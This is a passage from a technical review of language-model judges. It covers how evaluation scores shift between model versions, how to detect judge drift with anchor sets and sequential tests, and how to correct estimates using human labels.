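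All five shifts in severity are larger than chance would explain. Two of the new versions were more lenient and three were stricter, with successive Sonnet versions shifting in opposite directions. A school that graded last year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6 could see scores drop by 133 points even if the students wrote just as well.

Kappa changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift without affecting agreement with humans. The correlations, however, changed by at most 0.03 and never fell. Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays slightly more like humans than Sonnet 4.5 did, but its kappa was far lower, apparently because it scored nearly everything too low. A team that monitors only correlation will probably miss a version change like this, but kappa may reveal it.

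The websites did not document who gave the human scores. This affects any claim that a judge is harsher than people, but not the shift between two versions, which graded the same essays. A more serious limitation is that all the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, so a shift may come partly from how Amazon served them. The judges also had too little room to write out their reasoning before scoring, and judges that do write it out may behave differently.

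### Whether a newer judge is a better one

A team might accept that old and new scores are not comparable if the new judge is better. Pairwise verdicts are useful for checking whether it is, because a general change in severity should not affect them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, mostly by having them choose the better of two answers to general requests.

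Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. The only robust gain in the study came from using a larger model of the same generation. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on one test from 46.3% to 61.7%. The newest MiniMax release still showed position bias, changing 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

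A new model version can change many verdicts while accuracy stays the same. The significance test that Yang and colleagues used compares how many verdicts became right with how many became wrong. If a new version corrects 50 old mistakes and makes 50 new ones, the test shows no difference, although 100 verdicts have changed.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured such losses in another task, where judges graded how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. One prompt asked for the grade directly. The other asked the judge to check the passage against a set of questions, and the grade was derived from the answers. The table gives the percentage of grades that exactly matched the human grade on one of the two test sets.

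| Replacement | Direct prompt, old and new | Question-based prompt, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8, 35.6 | 39.0, 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7, 47.6 | 44.8, 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash | 48.3, 45.0 | 49.8, 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1, 42.8 | 47.9, 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8, 36.1 | 15.2, 56.4 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0, 35.9 | 14.1, 31.1 |

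Newer model versions are not consistently better or worse judges. The move to GPT-5 Mini made the judge much worse with one prompt and better with the other. Some of the losses may again reflect a change in how severely the model grades more than in how well it judges. When Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen2.5-7B, exact matches under the direct prompt fell by 15 points, but the correlation with the human grades rose slightly, from 0.535 to 0.547.

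Under the direct prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini produced a loss rate of 28.0%. The loss rate measures how often the new model failed to grade correctly a passage that the old one had graded correctly. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the old model's correct grades, but their other results fit only if it is a share of all the passages. On that reading, nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades were lost, and Llama 3.1 lost more than a quarter of Llama 3's, even though it was right much more often overall. Small updates had lower loss rates, with only 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

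Yu and colleagues confirmed that the overall results for the Gemini models barely changed when they repeated the runs. They did not report how many individual grades changed, so noise may account for some of the smaller losses, but it cannot explain a fall of 20 points.

The most recent comparison tests models close to the current frontier on peer review. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models rate submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 1 to 4, with a 3 or 4 counting as a vote to accept. Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, and Opus 5.5 only 10%. On 60 of these papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash voted to accept 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15%. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance with either pair of models.

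Changing the model version affected the ranking of papers much less than their ratings. Guo also asked each model where a paper stood among all submissions. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' answers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. Opus 4.6 voted to accept 58% of those papers and Opus 5.5 voted to accept 14%, while human reviewers gave accepting ratings in 30% of their reviews. The newer version was somewhat closer to the human rate, but it was too strict instead of too lenient.

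Telling the models the expected acceptance rate did not make them match it. When the prompt stated that about 30% of papers are accepted and asked for ratings to match, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Acceptance rates for the OpenAI models in the study changed less, partly because they were low in every version.

Guo then investigated whether the newer models criticised the papers more or drew harsher conclusions from the same criticism. The method was to remove all scores and recommendations from the written critiques, then have each version rate both versions' critiques without seeing the papers. For Opus, this divided the total fall of 51 points on 79 papers into three parts:

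- **Critique, −35 points.** Critiques by Opus 5.5 received fewer accepting ratings than those by Opus 4.6, whichever version rated them. A GPT model that rated the same critiques produced the same difference.
- **Scorer, +14 points.** Given the same critique, Opus 5.5 was the more lenient of the two.
- **Verdict, −30 points.** Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of papers in its own reviews but only 28% when it later read its own critiques without the papers. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 14% and 7%. The older version had been more generous than its own criticism suggested, and the newer one much less so.

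After all critiques were rewritten in the same neutral form, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those by Opus 4.6 listed 12. A GPT model found that the papers supported most of the weaknesses listed by both versions (83% and 87%), so the newer version apparently had not just invented more faults. On a smaller set where the models could also see the paper, the critique effect remained but the scorer effect reversed to −14 points, so the scorer effect is less certain.

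This matters for any judge that writes its reasons before its score. A new version may list more faults in the same text, which can lower the score even if the new version penalizes each fault no more heavily. Guo's results do not yet show which Opus version predicts acceptance better, because the conference will not announce its decisions until 16 December 2026.

### Direct evidence on summaries

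There is much less direct evidence on judges of summaries than on these other tasks, and most of it mixes a version change with something else. The earliest comes from G-Eval, with whose prompt GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at ranking SummEval's summaries, but that result does not measure severity. *Who Drifted* (2026) changed the judge on a fixed set of summaries of Reddit posts to test a method for detecting such changes.

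The most informative figures come from FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard that tests whether models' answers stay within a given document. Its tasks include more than summarization, but the judge makes the same decision as in faithfulness labeling. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second edition that kept the tasks and replaced the judges. The leaderboard's makers chose the new judges by testing several models on 320 answers with known labels. The counts in the table are derived from the published accuracy figures, assuming that the larger group of 252 answers is faithful and the other 68 are unfaithful.

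| Judge | Judging prompt | Answers flagged | Unfaithful answers caught (of 68) | Faithful answers wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Second | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 75 | 33 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Second | 29 | 12 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Second | 73 | 31 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | First | 49 | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | First | 37 | 19 | 18 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 6% of the answers unfaithful, while Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 23% of the same answers unfaithful. The newer judge is more useful for finding errors, since the older one missed nine in ten of them. But the newer judge also raised three times as many false alarms, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower (75.9% against 76.9%). GPT-5, by contrast, flagged fewer answers and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o.

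The prompt mattered as much as the version. With the second prompt, GPT-5 flagged 115 of the 320 answers instead of 37. If a leaderboard's maintainers update the judge and the judging prompt together, they can't attribute a change in its rates to either one. Because only 68 answers were unfaithful, the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, which scores actual summaries, has changed its judge, but that judge is a small model trained specifically to detect unsupported text, not a language model that follows a prompt. *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara's announcement of one replacement, gives the example of a summary that names the director and writers of the film *Boyhood*, whom the source does not mention. The first version of the detector gave this summary 0.98 out of 1 for consistency, and the new version gave it 0.26.

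Tests by Tamber and colleagues on four sets of summaries are a better guide than a company's own example, which is bound to be favourable. The open version of the new detector raised average balanced accuracy from 59.8% to 65.8% when it checked whole summaries. Accuracy rose by 11 points on RAGTruth, whose training portion Vectara had used to train the detector, and by 13 points on summaries of council meetings, but fell from 78.9% to 76.6% on summaries by older systems.

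Tamber and colleagues also compared rankings of ten summarizing models. The ranking from Vectara's detector put 16 of the 45 possible pairs in a different order from the human annotations, while the ranking from FaithJudge with o3-mini did so for only six. This strongly suggests that the choice of judge can rearrange a leaderboard, but the two rankings did not use the same articles, and only FaithJudge used human annotations. Tamber and colleagues intend to replace o3-mini when a stronger judge is available, which could change the rates again.

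Later results from the leaderboard are also hard to compare. For its next edition, Vectara increased the number of articles from 1,000 to more than 7,700 and added much longer ones. If a summarizing model's hallucination rate rose between the two editions, the harder articles could be the reason.

One apparent change in how prompted judges perform on summaries is doubtful. Vectara tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on RAGTruth and found that precision (the share of flagged summaries that were unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful summaries that were flagged) were nearly swapped compared with the published values. It suspected that OpenAI had updated the models, but confusing the judge's labels with the human labels in the calculation would also swap precision and recall. Vectara was also promoting its own detector as an alternative to such judges.

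In studies of essays, proposals and peer reviews, judges' severity shifted between model versions, in both directions and in several model families, so pointwise scores of summaries probably shift too. Scores for coherence and relevance are the closest match, because they also require an overall judgement of quality. The size of a shift does not carry over between tasks. An essay judge's shift of 133 points out of 1,000 is little help in predicting how far a 1-to-5 relevance score would move, and nobody can predict the direction just from knowing that a model is newer.

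For faithfulness, the FACTS results are a better guide than the essays, because the judge can check each statement against the source. They suggest that a new version may find many more errors but also raise more false alarms. Rankings of clearly different summarization systems are the most likely to stay the same when the judge is replaced, since the same new judge would score every system's summaries. The peer-review rankings largely stayed the same. Systems that are nearly equal could still change places, especially if the new version gives more weight to a fault that one of them makes often.

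## Detecting and correcting a change in the judge

Suppose the average faithfulness score of a company's summarizer falls from 4.3 in May to 4.0 in June. The summarizer may have become worse, or the judge may have become harsher. The company cannot tell which from the scores alone, and if it guesses wrong, it may withdraw a good summarizer or keep a bad one.

The company can find out by having the judge score some of May's summaries again. Those summaries are the same as before, so if their scores have fallen too, the judge has changed. An anchor set is a collection of human-labeled summaries that a team keeps for this purpose. Before relying on one, the team has to decide how many anchors it needs, how large a difference in scores counts as a change, and what to do with the scores afterwards.

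### Checking whether the model is still the same

Some changes can be detected without scoring any summaries. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to hosted models every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the answer. These values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over two neighbouring windows of 24 samples.

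Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider), or a little under one change per endpoint per year. All but three affected open models, whose users might expect the weights to stay fixed, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers could not confirm the changes. Two providers they asked about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

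*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the model's output text, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. The test uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, tiny rounding differences make the model return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that it returns the same token every time.

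With this test, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Anyone using the old model as a judge would have received the new model's judgments under the old model's name.

Both tests can detect a single step of extra training, which might not affect a judge's scores at all. An alarm from either test is therefore a reason to score the anchors again, not evidence that the judge's scores have changed. Neither test can detect an edit to the team's own judging prompt.

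### A running bet on the anchors

*Who Drifted* describes a way to monitor the anchors continuously. All scores and human labels are first converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores the whole anchor set.
2. During monitoring, after every few new summaries, a program picks one anchor at random and the current judge scores it again.
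3. The program calculates the rescaled gap g = (y − h + 1) / 2, where y is the judge's new score and h is the human label. If the two agree, g is 0.5. If the judge is harsher than the human, g is lower.
4. The program compares g with q, the average gap from the first step, and updates a running product.

To detect a harsher judge, the program starts the product at 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

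e = 1 + λ(q − g)

This works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher, with λ as the size of each bet. If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average, so the bets are fair and the product does not tend to grow. If the judge has become harsher, g is usually below q and the product grows. A second product, with g − q in place of q − g, detects a more lenient judge. The program sets λ from earlier anchor scores only, because choosing the size of a bet after seeing the result would make it unfair. It also keeps λ small enough that the product cannot become negative.

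The alarm goes off when any product reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. By Ville's inequality, winnings that start at 1 in a fair game have at most a 1/M chance of ever reaching M. Each of the 2R products, two per criterion, therefore has at most an α/(2R) chance of causing a false alarm, so the total chance is at most α, however often the team checks.

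With one criterion and α = 0.05, the threshold is 2 × 1 / 0.05 = 40. Suppose the judge becomes harsher by 0.10, which is 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This lowers g by 0.05. With a fixed bet of 1 and no noise, each anchor scoring multiplies the product by 1.05, and the alarm comes after 76 scorings, since 1.05⁷⁶ is just over 40. If the judge scores one anchor for every five new summaries, it will have scored 380 new summaries by then.

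A larger bet triggers the alarm sooner. With q at 0.5, the largest permitted bet is 2, and the alarm would come after 39 scorings. Noise slows the product's growth, because a loss of 15% followed by a gain of 15% leaves the product lower than before. If g varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.15, a bet of 1 takes about 100 scorings to trigger the alarm instead of 76.

The anchor summaries, their sources and their human labels all stay the same, so only a change in the judge can change the anchor scores. A worse summarizer affects only the new summaries. "Judge" here includes everything that affects its scores, such as the prompt and the provider's software.

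The human labels contribute less to this detector than its description suggests, because they are the same before and after the change and cancel out. The average gap moves by exactly half of the change in the judge's average anchor score, so the judge's own first scores could replace h. A team does need human labels to find out whether the new judge is closer to people than the old one, or to correct the new judge's scores.

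### Naming the judge or the system

A second monitor watches the new summaries for a fall in quality. In *Who Drifted*, a cheap judge scores every new summary and the main judge scores a sample of them. The program then compares the times of the two alarms, with a guard window of W summaries:

- If the anchor alarm comes first, or no more than W summaries after the quality alarm, the verdict is "judge".
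- If the quality alarm comes and the anchors stay quiet for the next W summaries, the verdict is "system".
- If neither alarm comes, the verdict is "none".

Suppose W = 300 and the quality alarm comes at summary 1,000. If an anchor alarm follows by summary 1,300, for example at 1,250, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise, it is "system". The program has to wait because a harsher judge can set off both alarms, and the quality alarm may come first. With a wider window, the program is less likely to attribute a change in the judge to the summarizer, but the response to a real decline is slower.

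The verdict can be "system" even when the summarizer has not got worse. If users started to submit longer or more difficult documents, the scores of new summaries could fall while those of the anchors stayed the same. The rule also gives a verdict of "judge" when both the judge and the summarizer have changed.

### Results on summaries of Reddit posts

The study tested the detector on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries that people had rated for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. For each condition, it simulated 60 streams of 1,200 summaries in which the judge changed after the first 300. The anchor set had 200 summaries, and the judge scored one of them for every five new summaries. The false-alarm limit α was 0.1 for each monitor, so the anchor threshold was 80.

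For the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the criterion, equivalent to roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The study calls this a version change, but Flash is also a cheaper tier of model than Pro, so the higher scores may come from the change in tier rather than the newer version.

The detector caught this change in 50 of 60 streams, after a median of 555 summaries. It never attributed the change to the summarizer, but that was nearly guaranteed, because the quality monitor responds only to falling scores and this change raised them. With just 50 anchors and one scoring for every 20 summaries, the detector caught the change in only four streams. It would probably have caught some of the missed changes later, but the streams ended 900 summaries after the change.

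The second test kept the same model but used a stricter prompt, which told the judge to reserve the top grade for flawless work and to choose the lower grade when in doubt. Average scores fell by 0.10 to 0.23, enough to set off the quality monitor too. With a guard window of 300, the program gave the correct verdict every time. The study reports 240 of 240 runs, but its detailed results show only 120 runs with the changed prompt on TL;DR. In half of those 120, the summaries had also become worse, and "judge" counted as correct although it did not indicate the real decline.

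The stricter prompt was harder to identify on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers, where it lowered most scores less. With the same guard window, the program still attributed the drop in scores there to the system rather than the judge in 10 of 120 runs. A small change in the judge is therefore harder to detect and easier to mistake for a decline in quality.

Having too few anchors can be worse than having none, because a team would trust a wrong diagnosis from a monitor designed to prevent it. In another test, the study lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a guard window of 50. The program wrongly attributed the drop to the summarizer in 5 of 60 streams with 200 frequently scored anchors, but in 58 of 60 with 50 rarely scored anchors, because the quality alarm came long before the anchor alarm.

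The table compares the running bet with two other ways of analysing the same anchor scores on TL;DR. The repeated z-test checks after every anchor whether the recent average gap differs from the baseline at the 5% significance level. The Page–Hinkley test, which dates from 1954, adds up deviations from the baseline. The study set this test's threshold using 60 extra streams without a change.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Model change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
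|---|---|---|---|
| Running bet | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 3% | 40% | 100% |

On HelpSteer2, the repeated z-test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams because each repetition added another chance of error. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, but 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one, and each stream had 240 anchor scorings. A team can safely use an ordinary significance test if it fixes the number of tests beforehand and makes the significance level stricter to match.

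These results come from two real changes to one family of judges, and all 60 streams draw on the same 1,498 summaries, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would succeed with other judges. The streams also reused stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary between identical calls, so the baseline q is slightly uncertain, and a monitor that runs long enough could raise a false alarm because of that error. Scoring the anchors several times at the start makes this less likely.

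### Comparing two versions on the same texts

A team that knows the judge is about to change can have both versions score the same texts and test whether the average difference is zero, without needing a continuous monitor. Sunkavalli tried this on the Portuguese student essays, using the average of three runs for each score. For each of four of the five version changes, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change with 20 essays. The fifth, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000 between two versions of Claude Opus, needed about 100 essays.

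The number of texts depends on how much the difference between versions varies from text to text. If its standard deviation is σ and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of Δ at the 5% level, it needs about

n = 8(σ/Δ)²

For a judge that scores summaries from 1 to 5, with σ = 0.7, detecting a shift of 0.3 points requires 44 summaries, and detecting a shift of 0.1 points requires 392.

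Comparing the scores directly was more efficient than monitoring the judge's agreement with humans. With 20 essays, a test based on weighted kappa had only a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. The direct comparison also shows the direction and size of the shift, and it requires no human labels.

This comparison requires scores from the old version, which may become unavailable with little warning. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. A team that regularly scores its anchors and saves the results can make the comparison even after losing access to the old version.

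### Correcting the scores with anchors

The simplest correction is to measure how far the judge's average is from the human average on the anchors, then subtract that difference from every score. On essays outside the anchor set, Sunkavalli found that the judges' typical error (root mean square difference from the human score) was 191 points without calibration. Subtracting the average difference reduced it to 167 points with 10 anchor essays and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line between judge and human scores reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores only reduced it to 178, because it fitted chance patterns in the 100 anchors.

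Most of the benefit therefore came from the first few anchors, and most of the error remained. Calibration removes a judge's general harshness or leniency, but it can't correct a judge that overrates one essay and underrates another. (The human scores also contain errors, so even a perfect judge would not reach zero.)

This limited correction is enough to fix a comparison of averages. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 to an average of 0.1 points. Any single calibration would still be off by up to about 13 points in 95% of cases, because the result depends on which anchor essays are used.

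Decisions about individual texts improve much less. With a pass mark of 600, the harsh judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibration lowered this to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Calibration can therefore restore roughly the right number of passes without identifying the right texts. A publisher that uses a pass mark for summaries should expect the same kind of limit, though not the same percentages.

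A correction also applies only to the prompt and scale the team used to measure it. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall grade instead of five separate ones, the severity of some judges changed by more than half a standard deviation on the same essays.

### Whether to calibrate, rescore or withhold the new judge

Subtracting a constant works only if the new version differs mainly in severity. Zhang and Yang propose checking this with an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version goes into use. The old and new versions each score a few dozen anchors several times, and the team then asks three questions in order.

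| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new judge still distinguish good texts from bad? | More than half of the texts get the same score, or sound and flawed texts differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree less with each other than either does with itself, measured by Kendall's tau | Rescore the old texts with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
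| Has the severity changed? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Calibrate on the anchors |

The order matters because calibration helps only if the new judge passes the first two checks. Rescoring is often practical for summaries. If a team has kept the sources and the summaries, it can run the new judge on all of them so that every score comes from the same version. This requires model calls but no human work.

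Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the audit's success on their three main replacements is weak evidence that it works. They then applied the first and third checks, with the thresholds fixed, to two replacements of hosted models. In both cases the recommendation was to calibrate. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, they also tested calibration on 220 other proposals, where it reduced pass-or-fail disagreements between the versions from 33% to 19%.

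The second check is too strict as written. On the anchors, tau was 0.85 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of the same version. Under the rule in the table, the team would have had to rescore everything instead of calibrating. The same is true of the two Qwen versions, which differed mainly in severity. Almost any new version will rank a few texts differently, so a team needs to decide beforehand how large a drop in agreement would matter for its purpose.

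Calibration can also fail when the audit recommends it. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line on 24 anchors to convert the old version's scores into the new version's, then tried it on other proposals. For Gemma, the average gap between converted and actual scores grew from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. The old version had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the line's slope. For Qwen, the line overcorrected, leaving a gap about as large as the original but in the opposite direction. A team can catch such failures by keeping some labelled texts out of the fit and checking the correction on them.

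### When the anchors are misleading

The shift on the anchors may differ from the shift on the texts the judge normally scores. Gemma's new version was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the larger pool of proposals. For GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the pool (0.73). Using the anchors to correct the scores would therefore have overcorrected Gemma's and undercorrected GPT-5.5's.

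Differences in the mix of good and bad texts can produce such errors. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the pool, but 0.20 and 0.43 more lenient on the middle and strongest thirds. If 60% of an anchor set came from the weakest third and the rest were split evenly between the other two, the new version would seem 0.35 stricter. With 60% from the strongest third instead, it would seem 0.14 more lenient. An anchor set therefore needs some clearly bad summaries to test whether the judge can recognise them, but any estimate of the average shift has to weight good and bad summaries by how often they occur in normal use.

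About 24 anchors were enough for the audit to reach a stable conclusion on healthy judges, provided they included both sound and flawed texts. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors purely at random, 62% of the draws did not allow them to compare the two groups. Results close to a threshold need more anchors. The new Mistral version, which gave 93% of the pool the same score, would have failed the test of separating sound from flawed texts in only about half of their resampled anchor sets. Counting identical scores detected the problem much more reliably.

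Anchors from one kind of material may not represent another. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old version on research proposals, but not clearly so on computer code. A judge that scores both news and meeting summaries probably needs anchors of each kind. *Who Drifted* pools all its anchors, so it could easily miss a change that affects only one topic.

The labels and summaries in an anchor set can also become outdated. If a publisher changes its definition of relevance, the old labels no longer match its standard, and a judge that follows the new definition will appear to have drifted. If the summaries contain mostly the obvious errors of older systems, a team cannot use them to tell whether a new judge has become worse at finding subtle errors. When a team replaces its anchors, it should have the same judge version score both the old and new sets. Otherwise, it cannot separate a change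 in the judge from the difference between the sets.

Calibration depends on the quality of the human labels. The scores from SummEval's crowd workers barely distinguished good systems from bad ones, so calibrating a judge to them would have produced a precise correction towards the wrong scores. Anchors labelled by careful raters can be used to correct a judge's severity, but estimating the quality of new summaries also requires labels on a sample of those summaries.

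## Combining judge scores with a sample of human labels

Suppose a publisher has a judge check 10,000 new summaries for unfaithfulness, and the judge flags 24%. The true rate may differ because the judge makes mistakes, and anchors made from older summaries may not show how often it is wrong about the new ones. Human labels on a few hundred of the new summaries can help correct the estimate, and the publisher can combine them with the judge's verdicts in several ways.

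### One equation with three unknowns

The share of summaries that a judge flags, p, is

p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

- π is the true share of unfaithful summaries.
- Se, the sensitivity, is the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge flags.
- Sp, the specificity, is the share of faithful summaries that it passes.

Suppose 20% of the summaries are unfaithful. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 24% of all summaries, 16% correctly and 8% wrongly. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 flags 34%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 85%, so comparing them on that measure would not reveal the difference of ten percentage points between their reported rates.

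A team that knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This gives 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%, for either judge. Without knowing how often the judge misses unfaithful summaries and how often it wrongly flags faithful ones, the team has one equation and three unknowns. A reported rate of 24% could come from a perfect judge when the true rate is 24%. It could also come from a judge that misses 40% of unfaithful summaries and flags no faithful ones when the true rate is 40%, or from one that wrongly flags 24% of faithful summaries when none are unfaithful. Judging more summaries makes the 24% more precise but does not show which explanation is right.

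Knowing the judge's error rates roughly narrows the range of possible true rates only somewhat. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both at least 0.80, a reported rate of 24% is compatible with any true rate from 5% to 30%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and an extended version lets them vary between kinds of output. But any limits on those error rates must be based on other evidence, usually earlier human labels.

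*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the direction of the error also depends on the true rate. The judge that reports 24% when the true rate is 20% would report 17% if the true rate were 10%, but 38% if it were 40%. An improvement from 40% to 10% would therefore appear as a drop of 21 points instead of 30.

The same difficulty arises when researchers try to remove a suspected bias, such as a preference for long summaries, without human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length on SummEval made it harder to find the best summaries, because people had also given longer summaries higher scores.

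### Whether several judges can replace the labels

With three judges, there seems to be enough data to estimate all the unknowns. Each summary gets one of eight patterns of verdicts, from three passes to three flags. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, so only seven are independent, and there are seven unknowns: the true rate, plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because every summary belongs to a class, faithful or unfaithful, that nobody observes directly. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates this way, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites it in connection with language models.

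The simple version of the model works only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If one judge misses the error in an unfaithful summary, the others must be no more likely to miss it than to miss the error in any other unfaithful summary. Because the model uses agreement as evidence of accuracy, it counts errors that the judges share as correct judgments.

Suppose 20% of summaries are unfaithful, and half of those contain only a subtle error that all three judges miss, such as a fact attached to the wrong person. If the judges make no other mistakes, they all flag the same 10% of summaries. The model would then estimate that all three judges are perfectly accurate and that the true rate of unfaithful summaries is 10%.

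Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of one leaderboard's questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. According to the paper, there was no known publicly stated link between the two. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may not make the judges more independent.

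*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 failed the same 160 questions, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong option.

Those were multiple-choice questions, but judges of summaries also miss some of the same errors. In the review by Atasoy and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both passed 13 summaries that contained real errors.

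Shared errors also limit how much adding judges helps. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation r, averaging the scores of n judges reduces noise only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.44, averaging nine judges reduces noise about as much as averaging two independent ones.

A more complex model can include the shared errors as extra unknowns, but three judges do not supply enough figures to estimate them. Disagreement still sets a lower limit on error. If two judges disagree on 15% of summaries, their error rates must add up to at least 15%. Their agreement sets no upper limit, because both can be wrong about the same summary.

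### Measuring the judge's error rates

Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels and putting them into the inverted formula. Suppose people label 200 of the publisher's 10,000 summaries, chosen at random, and find 40 unfaithful. The judge flagged 32 of those 40 and passed 144 of the 160 faithful ones, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.90. With these values, the formula gives a corrected rate of 20%.

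This estimate is uncertain because 200 labels determine the judge's error rates only roughly. Its standard error is approximately

√[ p(1 − p)/n + π² Se(1 − Se)/m_u + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m_f ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where n is the number of summaries judged, and m_u and m_f are the numbers of unfaithful and faithful summaries with human labels. (For the final interval, Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that matter mainly when there are few labels.) In the example, the 95% interval is 20% plus or minus 6.5 points. The judge's 10,000 verdicts contribute almost nothing to that uncertainty, so judging another 100,000 summaries would hardly narrow it.

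The 200 human labels alone also give 20%, with an interval of plus or minus 5.5 points, so in this case the publisher would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, assuming that the judge can check an unlimited number of summaries. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half of the summaries are unfaithful. By the same formula, both must exceed 89% when 20% of summaries are unfaithful and 96% when 5% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

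The correction removed the bias. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes used for calibration, the corrected win rates of six chatbots were close to the true ones on average. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another way to use the same labels in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled items and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on the labelled ones:

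estimate = average judge verdict + average (human label − judge verdict)

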